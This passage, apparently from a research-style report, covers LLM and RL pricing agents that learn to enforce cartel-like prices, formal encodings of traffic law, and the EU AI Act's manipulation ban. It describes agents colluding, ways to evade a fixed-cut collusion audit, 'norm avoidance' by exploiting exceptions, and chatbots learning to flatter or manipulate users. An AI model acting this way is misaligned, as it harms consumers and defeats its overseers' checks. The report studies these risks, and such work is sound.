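Even a firm that cares only about its current profit follows a rival's price cut by 0.29 to 0.44 of its size, because the firm's own best price falls when its rival gets cheaper. Tran and Yu therefore call a response enforcement only if it is larger than that and the firm that made the cut loses money by cutting.

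They trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices against different rivals, then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. The table shows results from the first training run for each rival. Both indices are 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level.

| Trained against | Price index | Profit index | Response to a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (untrained) | 13.12 | −1.69 | 0.00 |
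| Copies of itself | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| A rival that copies its last price | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| A rival that often undercuts | 1.16 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The last two pairs would look the same in any sales record. In both, the agents charge about twice their cost, slightly more than a monopolist would, and earn almost as much as a cartel. The agent trained against the copying rival had learned that undercutting is unprofitable, because that rival always matched the cut. When the agent is paired with a copy of itself, the copy doesn't match cuts. Lowering its price by 10% would earn the agent an extra 0.39 of a period's competitive profit over the next several periods, but it never tries this.

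The other agent had trained against a rival that undercut in about half of all periods, and it learned to match each cut because matching was profitable against that rival. When two copies of this agent compete and one cuts its price by 10%, the other matches the cut in full, and the first loses 0.18 of a period's competitive profit. The two copies therefore enforce a high price, although the agent was never trained to run a cartel.

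The enforcement is weak. Price cuts of up to 5% are still profitable. Only four of the nine training runs produced a pair that enforced its price, two of them narrowly. With so few runs, the true share of such runs could be anywhere from 14% to 79%. In two other runs, the copies undercut each other into a price war.

Larger models might enforce high prices more reliably. A price war would have stopped the cheating rival and earned more than matching its price, but the agents tried one only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to cheating, too rarely to learn it. When Tran and Yu forced price wars during training, the agents learned to wage them, mostly in situations like the forced ones. A model that explores more widely might find harsher punishments on its own. The trained models had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models a company would probably use, and faced one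 rival in a market with a fixed demand formula. GPT-5.2, which Tran and Yu tested without training, matched 10% price cuts in full but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

### Choosing which cuts to test

A counterfactual test needs a list of hypothetical events, and the result can depend on the list. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment by Calvano and colleagues with 1,024 pairs of agents. A one-period price cut lost money in 92% of the pairs, which supports the original interpretation. But the paper also calculates the most profitable plan against each agent's frozen policy, which might involve many price changes. This plan would raise profit by 17.5% on average. In their view, prices stay high because the agents never try such plans.

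The supposed punishment also followed price increases, which a cartel would have little reason to punish. When the researchers forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival lowered its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs.

Other learning methods may produce more convincing threats. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a newer algorithm and found that learned punishments made one-period deviations unprofitable in 36% of simulations. In the rest, the gain from deviating was typically only hundredths of a percent.

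If a regulator adopted Tran and Yu's audit with a fixed 10% price cut, developers would have a reason to train agents that pass it. An agent could ignore 10% cuts and punish 20% cuts, or punish only a rival that kept its price low for a week. Varying the size and length of the cuts would make evasion harder. The audit also requires a working copy of the competitor's software, which is usually private, so it may only show how an agent behaves towards a simulated rival.

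### Penalizing high prices

A developer could avoid counterfactual tests by penalizing prices above the competitive level. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, did this with language models that set prices after reading their past results. Garra reduced the profit reported to each agent:

reported profit = profit − (probability of detection × accumulated overcharge)

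The probability rises with the average market price, and the overcharge builds up while the firm charges above the competitive price. With the prompt that had led to the highest prices, the price index fell from 0.57 to 0.08. A written warning that the market was under observation lowered it only to 0.24. Garra ran each condition seven times, so these figures are rough.

Garra could calculate the competitive price because the simulation had a known demand formula. A real company would have to estimate it, and if the estimate were too low, the penalty would apply to ordinary prices.

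Even with a perfect estimate, the penalty would apply to some lawful conduct. US law generally lets a single firm charge whatever its customers will pay, and Tran and Yu's first high-priced pair charged monopoly prices although neither agent would have punished the other for cutting its price. The penalty also misses some illegal conduct. Competitors who agree on a price break US law even if that price is no higher than it would be under competition. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes a less obvious case, in which each firm's prices look competitive on their own but the firms coordinate when they raise and lower them. Customers then have fewer chances to find one firm cheap while the other is expensive.

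### Penalizing responses to rivals

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, instead penalize an agent for treating a rival differently after a price cut:

r′ = r − λ · ½ Σ over prices *a* of | P(*a* after a low rival price) − P(*a* after a high rival price) |

P is how often the agent charges the price *a*. A rival's price is low if it is below the median of that rival's recent prices. The half-sum has the same form as Meta's variance. Suppose an agent can charge only two prices, and charges the lower one 80% of the time after a rival's price is low but 10% of the time otherwise. The half-sum is 0.7, so with λ at 0.2 the agent loses 0.14 per period, on a scale where monopoly profit is 1.

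Two agents that ignore each other could still both charge the monopoly price forever. To prevent this, Sivachandran and Paleja also feed each agent invented experiences in which it undercuts the other and the other doesn't react. With both measures, the profit index of Q-learning agents fell from 0.88 to 0.003.

The penalty alone reduced the index only partly. One likely reason is that once an agent's behaviour has settled, the penalty deducts the same amount whichever price the agent picks next, so it doesn't change which price looks best. This also casts doubt on the paper's proof that a large enough penalty removes every threat, because the proof assumes that the agent compares whole policies, whereas Q-learning compares single actions.

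The penalty comes close to the order that Breyer doubted a court could give. A developer can give that order to an agent, but the agent would then lose reward for lowering its price because a competitor has, which is ordinary competition. If it stopped doing that, its customers would pay more. Yet the penalty would be zero for a textbook cartel in which two owners agree to charge 1.92 and set their agents never to change the price.

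### Requiring low regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang start from a definition of competition. In their proposal, a seller is not colluding if its prices are close to the best it could have charged, given what its competitors actually charged. They measure the distance by calibrated regret, also called swap regret, which is the extra profit per round that the seller could have earned by consistently replacing some of its prices with others:

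regret = max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ [ uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ) ]

Here pₜ is the price in round *t*, T is the number of rounds, and uₜ(*p*) is what the agent would have earned in that round by charging *p* if competitors' prices had stayed the same. The function σ is a replacement rule, such as "charge 1.66 whenever you charged 1.92".

In the two-firm example, that rule would have earned about 7 more per period, so a firm that keeps charging 1.92 alongside its rival has a regret of at least that much. The firm may be holding back because it expects retaliation, but the formula leaves retaliation out. High regret therefore shows that the firm passed up a profitable price cut, and the auditor doesn't need to know how the rival would have responded. Both of Tran and Yu's high-priced pairs would fail the test.

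The auditor needs to know how much the seller would have sold at other prices. The seller can provide this evidence by occasionally charging those prices and logging its sales. According to Hartline's survey *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), halving the permitted regret roughly quadruples the number of rounds the test needs.

A simpler measure, external regret, is how much more a seller would have earned by charging the best single fixed price over the whole period. Hartline and colleagues show that a colluding seller can have zero external regret. In their example, competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, but one seller always charges 0.66. The other can recognize customers who won't pay much, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. No single price would have earned this second seller more, so its external regret is zero. Its calibrated regret is positive,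 because it would have earned more by charging 0.60 wherever it charged 0.66.

*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) proves a similar result for the standard two-firm model. If both sellers have low calibrated regret, their prices end up close to the competitive level. Sellers with low external regret, however, can reach very high prices when customers must buy something.

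Both sellers have to meet the requirement. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that near-monopoly prices can arise when one seller uses a no-regret algorithm and the other optimizes against it. In *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026), Hartline replies that this is not collusion, because only one seller is behaving non-competitively.

For RL, the requirement amounts to a limit on foresight. Nisan and Zerah note that agents of the kind they study can't accept a loss now for a gain later, whereas Q-learning is designed to make that trade. Consistent with this, when Tran and Yu trained agents against the cheating rival without credit for later profits, the agents' profit index was 0.08 instead of 0.96. Limiting foresight is not always enough, though, since Hartline's survey describes simple learners that reach high prices through statistical mistakes.

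A developer who adopted the low-regret requirement would be following a stricter rule than the law, which doesn't require firms to be short-sighted. A new café that sells coffee at a loss for a month to attract regulars has high regret, and so does a shop whose owner prices badly. Hartline accepts that bad pricing would fail the requirement, because a regulator may be unable to tell a naive seller from a manipulative one. The requirement would also prohibit the tacit coordination that US courts have declined to punish, though its supporters may consider that an advantage.

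Some cartels would still pass the audit, because the auditor doesn't know a seller's costs and assumes whichever plausible cost makes the regret lowest. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) simulated Q-learning sellers that had reached high prices. The sellers failed when the auditor had a narrow range for their costs, but passed when the range extended far above the true cost. Colluding firms could exploit this by pricing as if their costs were higher.

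### Restricting the data

Recent US measures mostly concern the information that pricing software uses. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that it used their confidential data to align prices. They agreed a settlement on 24 November 2025. Fenwick's *DOJ's RealPage Settlement* explains that it sets separate limits for running the software and training its models. RealPage may no longer use competitors' nonpublic data to determine rents, and the Justice Department adds that it must not collect such data through market surveys for use in its recommendations. CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent* reports that certain training data must be at least a year old. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported court approval on 18 May, although its summary called the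 approval preliminary.

These terms are much easier to encode than a ban on collusion. A program can check where a record came from and how old it is, and reject it before it reaches the model. But the restriction would not have affected the agents in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, which needed only prices that any customer could see. Common Dreams quoted a critic of the settlement who objected that using public data to fix prices is still price fixing.

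California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, is broader. It applies to a "common pricing algorithm", which Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* describes as one that has two or more users and uses competitor data. The statute prohibits using such an algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, or coercing others to adopt its recommended prices. It doesn't define "coerce", as Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) points out. A New York law covers only residential property, according to Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith's *AB 325 and SB 763*.

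If two shops used the same language model and each gave it the other's last price, the model might count as a common pricing algorithm. But the shops would break the California statute only if there was also an agreement or coercion. Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* notes that a firm's own pricing tool falls outside that part of the law.

AB 325 also makes it easier to sue over an alleged agreement, whether or not the firms shared software. Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) explains that a complaint no longer has to include facts that rule out independent action, which helps plaintiffs who can point only to parallel prices. Two firms whose agents had separately learned to charge the same high price might have to defend themselves in court. A forced-deviation audit could help a firm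 show that its agent doesn't punish price cuts, but the audit couldn't show that the owners had never agreed on a price.

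## Careful driving: traffic law as logic, and the exceptions it needs

Many traffic rules set numerical limits on things a car's computer can measure precisely, such as speed. This makes traffic law look easier to encode than competition law, which can depend on things no instrument measures, such as why two shops charge the same price. But an agent that learns to drive also needs to account for the general duty to take care and for exceptions to the numerical rules, such as those for ambulances and police directions.

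### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to drive "without due care and attention", meaning below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. Courts consider the circumstances that such a driver would have noticed and any that the accused knew about. They must compare the accused with an imaginary driver whose behaviour nobody has fully written down, whereas applying a speed limit only requires comparing two numbers.

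The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 extends this benchmark to self-driving vehicles by requiring the government to publish safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government published a draft for consultation on 17 June 2026 (Department for Transport, *Automated vehicles*, 2026). The draft contains ten principles, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and the consultation closed on 9 September. The principles are based on five themes: vehicle control, hazard perception and reaction, obeying traffic rules, interaction with other road users, and adapting to road conditions (Department for Transport, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). The website Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the government expects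 the full regulatory framework by late 2027.

Only one of the five themes is about traffic rules, and the other four restate the duty of care in more detail. A developer still has to work out what it means to anticipate a hazard.

A court decides whether one person drove carelessly on one occasion, but regulators will use the principles to authorise vehicles and to evaluate whole fleets each year. The Act treats a vehicle as travelling legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. This test is close to the limit on expected violations in the sales example, which had no basis in consumer law, and it has the same weakness. A fleet that causes 40 injuries on journeys where careful humans would have caused 100 meets the benchmark, even if 30 of the 40 happen at one type of roundabout that its software handles badly.

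Crash statistics don't directly give the figure of 100 either, because they cover all drivers, including drunk and careless ones. Someone has to estimate how much safer careful, competent drivers are.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Even a speed limit leaves room for interpretation. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti asked 52 programmers to automate speeding tickets. They recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and gave every programmer the recording and the speed limits along the route. The programmers, computer science students at the US Military Academy at West Point, worked separately and had two weeks.

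The researchers told one group to implement the letter of the law and another to implement its intent. They gave a third group a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had both reviewed. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the programs ranged from some that issued no tickets for the journey to one that issued a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. The written specification reduced the disagreement but did not eliminate it.

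Part of the disagreement was about leniency. Police officers usually tolerate driving slightly over the speed limit, as Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) notes, and the programs that followed the letter of the law issued far more tickets than an officer would. Some tolerance also made practical sense, because the car exceeded the limit on hills even with cruise control set exactly to the limit.

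The programmers also had to decide what counts as one offence, because a minute of speeding recorded by a sensor every second could count as sixty offences or as one. The question hardly arises for an officer with a speed gun, who takes only one reading.

This choice affects how a learning agent drives, even when the speed limit stays the same. Suppose speeding earns the agent 1 point per second and each ticket deducts 20 points. If the agent gets one ticket for each continuous stretch of speeding, it gains points overall from any stretch longer than 20 seconds, and once over the limit it has no reason to slow down. If it gets a ticket every second, it always loses points overall by speeding.

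According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, almost all said no, and the one who said yes wanted a secret exception for herself. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), by the same four researchers, later argued that legislators wrote many laws assuming that enforcement would be lenient and incomplete. Some existing systems build in leniency, such as red-light cameras, which often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. If the paper is right, a developer who trains an agent never to exceed 30 mph may be enforcing a stricter law than the legislature had in mind. But software can hold a steady 29 more easily than a human can, so it isn't obvious that a self-driving car deserves the same tolerance.

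Including a legal expert on the team may not prevent such problems. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which fifteen teams turned part of the US bankruptcy code into an advice program. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Even when the team had a legal expert, most of the programs gave incorrect advice and made the law look harsher than it is, and the participants did not notice the errors. The teams were small and the lawyers were still students, so this is weak evidence about what an experienced legal department could do. But it suggests that the reviewed specification in the speeding experiment helped because someone had settled the questions in writing before the programming started.

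### A following-distance rule in temporal logic

A speed limit applies to a single moment, but many traffic rules describe how events follow one another. Researchers often write these in temporal logic, the language that Alshiekh and colleagues used for their shields. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), by Sebastian Maierhofer and colleagues, expresses German motorway rules this way.

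Section 4 of Germany's road traffic regulations requires drivers to keep far enough behind the vehicle in front to be able to stop if it brakes suddenly. It also prohibits the driver in front from braking hard without a compelling reason. A simplified translation, with *a* as the car behind and *b* as the car in front, is:

G( follows(*a*, *b*) ∧ ¬O₍₀,₃₎ cuts_in(*b*, *a*) → **safe_distance**(*a*, *b*) )

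G( **brakes_hard**(*b*) → **good_reason**(*b*) )

G means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "if … then". O₍₀,₃₎ means "at some moment in the last three seconds". The first line requires car *a* to keep a safe distance whenever it follows car *b*, unless *b* has cut in during the last three seconds. Without that exception, *a* would break the rule as soon as another driver pulled in front of it.

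A computer can check these formulas against a recorded journey only after somebody defines the terms in bold. The table shows what still needs to be defined.

| Term | What the developer has to decide |
|---|---|
| safe_distance | How many metres are enough at each speed, and on what road surface |
| brakes_hard | The deceleration at which ordinary braking becomes hard braking |
| good_reason | Which events justify it: a child, a dog, a squirrel, a plastic bag that looks like a dog |

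The first two are matters of degree, like tyre wear, but "good reason" has open texture, meaning that no list can cover in advance everything that might count as one. A car that braked for a reason missing from the developer's list would violate the formula even if every court accepted that reason.

The translation also omits the phrase "in der Regel", or "as a rule". In the German text, this phrase allows exceptions to the sufficient-distance requirement without listing them, whereas G allows only those already in the formula.

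### Putting numbers on due care

The best-known attempt to define a safe distance is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted to formalize the duty of care, so that a car that followed the model would never be to blame for a crash, although other drivers could still hit it. For one car following another, the minimum distance is:

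d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case within certain limits. The front car brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. The rear car accelerates at *a* until it responds, then brakes at b_min, the least braking the model requires of it.

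Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) and the response time is half a second. Let *a* be 2, b_min be 4 and b_max be 8, all in metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it responds and 55.1 metres while braking. The front car needs 25 metres to stop. The rear car must stay about 40 metres behind, which is the two-second gap that the Highway Code recommends for faster roads in good conditions.

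The main objection is that setting the parameters still requires a legal judgment. Raising b_min from 4 to 6 cuts the required distance from 40 metres to 22. A modern car can brake at either rate on a dry road, and neither the formula nor the law of negligence determines which one a careful driver would assume. The more cautious value also causes problems in heavy traffic, where other drivers will move into a 40-metre gap and the car will have to drop back each time.

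RSS makes the disagreement more manageable because regulators can argue about whether a careful driver brakes at 4 or 6 m/s² and publish the answer, which is harder to do with "due care". The model also has rules for cutting in and for places with a limited view, but it covers only the dangers its designers described. A driver who kept the right distance from every car could still be careless, for instance by not slowing down when a ball rolled into the road.

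### A supervisor that reasons about norms

Neither the temporal formulas nor RSS makes it easy to add exceptions. In 2021, Emery Neufeld and colleagues designed a "normative supervisor" to handle them. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes and extends this supervisor, a separate program that uses defeasible logic, in which a conclusion holds unless something overrides it.

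Neufeld's example is the rule in some countries that drivers may turn right at a red light if it is safe. The supervisor needs four norms:

- At a red light, proceeding is forbidden.
- Turning right counts as proceeding.
- Moving within one metre of another object counts as unsafe.
- At a red light, turning right is permitted if it is safe.

The permission is a "defeater". It can't establish a duty by itself, but it stops the prohibition from applying to a safe right turn. The one-metre limit is one possible safety condition, and a real system would need many more.

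At each step, the supervisor converts what the agent observes into facts, such as "the light is red" and "nothing is within one metre". It combines these facts with the norms to form a defeasible theory. The theorem prover SPINdle then determines which actions the theory forbids. The supervisor removes those actions, and the agent picks the remaining action with the highest value.

Suppose the agent values driving straight on at 8, turning right at 5 and waiting at 1. At a red light with a clear junction, the prover rules out only driving straight on, so the agent turns right. If a cyclist is within a metre of the car's path, the permission to turn right no longer applies and the agent waits. To add an exception for police directions, the developer would write one more norm and give it priority, without changing the other four.

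This is a kind of shield, but an ordinary shield may have no action to allow when every action is forbidden. Suppose an ambulance comes up behind the waiting car and another norm forbids blocking it. Driving on, turning and waiting would then all break a norm. In such cases the supervisor uses a "lesser evil" module, which scores each action by how much of the normative system it violates and allows only the least bad. How to measure the violation is a further legal question. If the module only counted broken norms, blocking an ambulance and injuring a cyclist might get the same score.

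### Teaching the norms during training

A filter doesn't teach the agent to plan ahead. Neufeld gives the example of a car whose best route crosses private land. The supervisor stops the car at the boundary, and it has to turn back, though it could have taken a lawful route from the start. Neufeld therefore also used the supervisor during training to penalize the agent whenever the prover found its action forbidden.

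The experiment used the video game *Pac-Man* on a five-by-three grid with one ghost. Eating the ghost earned 200 points, but the norms required Pac-Man to be "benevolent" and classed eating a ghost as not benevolent. The table shows averages over 1,000 test games after 9,000 training games.

| Agent | Games won | Score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
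| Ordinary training, with filter | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0.000 |
| Training with penalties | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Training with penalties, with filter | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The filter stopped the ordinary agent from eating ghosts but made it play badly. The agent trained with penalties still committed about one violation in seven games. Adding the filter to that agent removed almost all of these violations, so most of them must have been avoidable, and training had not found the fully compliant policy. The combination also gave the best score. When Neufeld added a norm that permitted eating the ghost, the agent trained with penalties behaved exactly like the ordinary one, so the exception worked as intended.

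Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty doesn't matter for agents that put compliance first. This doesn't contradict the sales example, where the outcome depended on it, because the proof doesn't cover agents that trade compliance against other goals. One of the two training methods ranks the objectives, so the agent finds the actions with the fewest expected violations and uses the game score only to choose among them. The other adds the penalty to the score with a weight, which still has to be large enough. Both methods produced the same policy here.

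Ranking compliance first would be a problem on real roads, because every journey carries some risk of an infraction. If profit is used only to break ties, the car's best option might be to stay parked. The ranking method has a threshold that could prevent this by treating all sufficiently small expected violations as equal. Neufeld set it at zero, but a developer working under the British Act could raise it to whatever risk the regulator considers acceptably low.

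### Duties that follow a violation

The supervisor treats a defeated norm as if it had never applied. In Neufeld's example, a parent speeds to take a dying child to hospital. The duty to the child defeats the speed limit, so the agent receives no penalty. That seems right if the emergency was beyond the driver's control, but less so if the agent's own earlier choices created the conflict, because the agent then has no incentive to avoid the same conflict in future.

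Duties that arise only from a violation are harder for this version of the supervisor to handle. Suppose a car must stop at a pedestrian crossing, and if it doesn't stop, it must at least slow down. The duty to stop forbids every other action equally, so the agent receives the same penalty for driving through the crossing slowly as for doing so at full speed.

To handle such cases, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, rebuilt the filter using answer set programming (ASP). In ASP, a developer states rules and a solver finds the combinations of facts and actions that satisfy them. The solver may break rules called "weak constraints", but each violation adds a penalty with a level and a weight. The solver adds up the weights within each level and minimizes the total at the highest level first, even if that raises the totals at lower levels.

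This lets a developer encode an exception differently from a duty that follows a violation. In the paper's example, a holiday cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. Treating the second rule as an exception would make white fences lawful. Likewise, slowing down at the crossing would become an acceptable alternative to stopping if it were encoded as an exception, when it should only be the less serious violation. Hatschka and colleagues report that an agent using their filter played *Pac-Man* about as well as one using the earlier filter, with results they consider ethically preferable. Developers still have to choose the levels and weights and decide whether several minor duties can together match a major one.

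### Arguments from several stakeholders

An exception to a norm can also have its own exception, and people may disagree about both. Alcaraz's doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), proposes a pipeline in which advisors representing stakeholders, such as the user, the police and the manufacturer, supply arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. In the title's analogy, the learning agent is Pinocchio, who pursues reward, and the advisors are the cricket who acts as his conscience.

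In systems of this kind, one argument can attack another, and an argument stands if all its attackers have been defeated. Suppose a taxi is subject to a norm against speeding. The passenger's advisor argues that the norm should not apply because the passenger is seriously ill. The police advisor replies that an ambulance is already waiting at the next corner. This reply defeats the passenger's argument, so the norm applies again. Anyone can later read the arguments to see why the taxi kept to the limit, which is much harder when a penalty is spread through the weights of a neural network.

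Writing out all these arguments by hand takes a lot of work, so Alcaraz also presents an algorithm to extract them automatically. But the algorithm can't supply a reason that no stakeholder has yet needed to raise.

Alcaraz also identifies "norm avoidance", a problem for any system with exceptions: an agent may learn to bring about the circumstances in which a norm stops applying. If a taxi is allowed to speed with a sick passenger on board and earns more for faster trips, it has an incentive to seek out sick passengers, or to pick up anyone who claims to be ill. Each trip would comply with the norms as written. A human driver could do the same, but training automatically rewards an agent for it, so every exception a developer adds gives the agent another way to avoid a norm. The thesis proposes ways to reduce norm avoidance, and tests a distinction between norms defeated by the agent and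 norms defeated by something outside it. Neufeld's treatment of the speeding parent lacks a similar distinction.

### Recognizing an exception on the road

Henry Prakken's *On the problem of making autonomous vehicles conform to traffic law* (2017) shows that Dutch traffic law has the features that have traditionally made law hard to represent in software, including exceptions, conflicts between rules, vague terms and the need for common sense. For example, a police officer's directions override signs and ordinary rules. A general provision also forbids anyone to endanger or obstruct traffic, so a car can obey every specific rule and still break the law. The car may also have to break a specific rule to avoid causing an obstruction, such as by crossing a solid line when that is the only way past a fallen tree.

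Defeasible logic can represent such conflicts once it has the facts. Supplying the facts takes common sense, for example to see that a man in a bright jacket is directing traffic and not hailing a taxi. The formal systems mostly leave this to another component. Neufeld's supervisor relies on a function that labels each state with the facts that are true in it. Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, translated the Highway Code's rules for junctions into a logic program and assumed that the sensor readings were correct. One of those rules requires drivers to stop at a stop sign and wait for a "safe gap" before moving off, and the program can apply it only if another component has found the gap.

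Sartor and colleagues leave some exceptions to be decided afterward. In their simulation, monitoring agents record each apparent violation, and "validators" later decide whether it was punishable or fell under an exception. This restores some of the discretion that the speeding programs lacked. But the vehicle still has to decide what to do at the time, and if a developer waits for the validators before assigning penalties, the agent gets that feedback late.

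An exception can be simple to write but depend on context that is hard to recognize. Suppose a driverless car on a freeway comes to a construction closure, and later to some patrol cars that are driving slowly to hold back traffic. Drivers may normally use a freeway lane, and may normally pass slower vehicles when the next lane is clear. The closure defeats the first permission, and the patrol cars defeat the second. Each exception takes one line of defeasible logic, but it is harder to tell from camera images that the patrol cars are controlling the traffic and not just travelling in it. Most human drivers would work this out, even if they had never seen it before, by asking what the officers were trying to do.

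## Manipulating people: the EU ban and agents trained on user feedback

Unlike a driving agent, which earns its reward by moving a car, a chatbot can earn reward only through people. They read its messages and then click, buy something or press a thumbs-up button, so its training always rewards some influence on their minds. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative influence, so developers have to distinguish it from teaching, advice and ordinary persuasion, which also change people's minds.

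### What the AI Act bans

Article 5(1)(a), as worded in RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices*, covers subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" and deceptive techniques. Using one breaks the ban only if two other conditions are met. The technique must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. As in the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, that means impairing their ability to make an informed decision enough to change what they decide. The distortion must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

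The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but the Act leaves most of these words undefined. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) offer a non-binding interpretation. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the words mean.

Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness, as when a video flashes text too quickly for viewers to notice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The Commission describes purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed or "objectively aim" to undermine a person's free choice, typically by exploiting a bias or weakness. It says that a technique can be purposefully manipulative even if no human intends the manipulation. One of its examples is a system that learned to manipulate because doing so improved its human feedback. Incidental manipulation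 falls outside the ban if the provider took appropriate precautions.

The phrase "objective or effect" also means that a violation doesn't require intent, the main difficulty of the spoofing ban. But to establish an effect, developers have to know what the user would otherwise have decided, and a chat log doesn't record that.

To judge whether behaviour was distorted, the Commission again follows consumer law and asks how the average member of the targeted group would react. It accepts that there may be no such group when an agent writes a different message for every user, and allows authorities to examine the effect on a particular person instead.

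The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and on how vulnerable the affected people are. This threshold, which consumer law lacks, excludes many systems from the ban. The Commission's examples of systems outside the ban include a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking.

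The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but Paul, Weiss's *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists no change to the manipulation ban. The amendment added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that these bans took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A classifier can check a system's output for such images, although it can't determine whether the person consented. Manipulation is harder to find this way because the same sentence can inform one reader and manipulate another.

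### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Researchers don't agree on a definition of manipulation either. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier definitions and finds that they combine four properties in different ways.

An agent has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. It may never act on the incentive, for instance because it never discovers how. It has *intent* if its behaviour comes from something like planning, which is as hard to establish here as it was for the trading agents. Influence is *covert* to the extent that people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. In this account, influence that people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't.

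*Harm* means the person is worse off than they would have been without the influence. Not everything that looks like manipulation is clearly harmful. For example, many more people register as organ donors when the form enrols them by default, partly because opting out takes effort. Default enrolment takes advantage of their inertia, but many people would call the result good.

Three invented cases show how this account and the AI Act can diverge. In the first, a fitness app reminds its user to exercise ten times a day until they give in. In the second, a railway's booking agent notices that a customer is nervous and mentions several real, recent plane crashes to get the customer to take the train. In the third, a companion chatbot flatters a lonely user, who talks to it for four hours every evening.

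| | Nagging reminder | Tailored true argument | Flattering companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes, if exercise earns reward | Yes, if ticket sales earn reward | Yes, if approval or talking time earns reward |
| Intent | Plausible if the app adjusts its timing to the user | Plausible if the agent picks the facts for this customer | Unclear, since it may flatter everyone |
| Covertness | None | The customer doesn't know why the agent chose those facts | The user sees the praise but may not know what it is for |
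| Harm | Usually none | A slower or dearer journey | Depends on how the user would otherwise spend the time |
| AI Act | Lawful unless it leads to serious harm | Probably lawful | Depends on the harm |

Because the reminder is completely open, it would be coercion at most under Carroll and colleagues' distinction, though they note that some philosophers count pressure as a form of manipulation. The Commission is more concerned with the consequences. In its example, a well-being chatbot pushes users to exercise excessively without rest or water, and the ban applies if the provider has not guarded against serious harm, such as a heart attack. The same ten reminders could therefore be harmless for one user and dangerous for another, and the app may have no medical information to distinguish the two users.

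In the railway example, the agent can still be manipulating the customer even though the crashes really happened. Carroll and colleagues give almost the same example of manipulating someone with true statements, and the Commission, like the Directive, accepts that accurate information can mislead. But an extra €40 and three hours on a train are probably not significant harm, so the agent would probably have manipulated the customer without breaking the Act.

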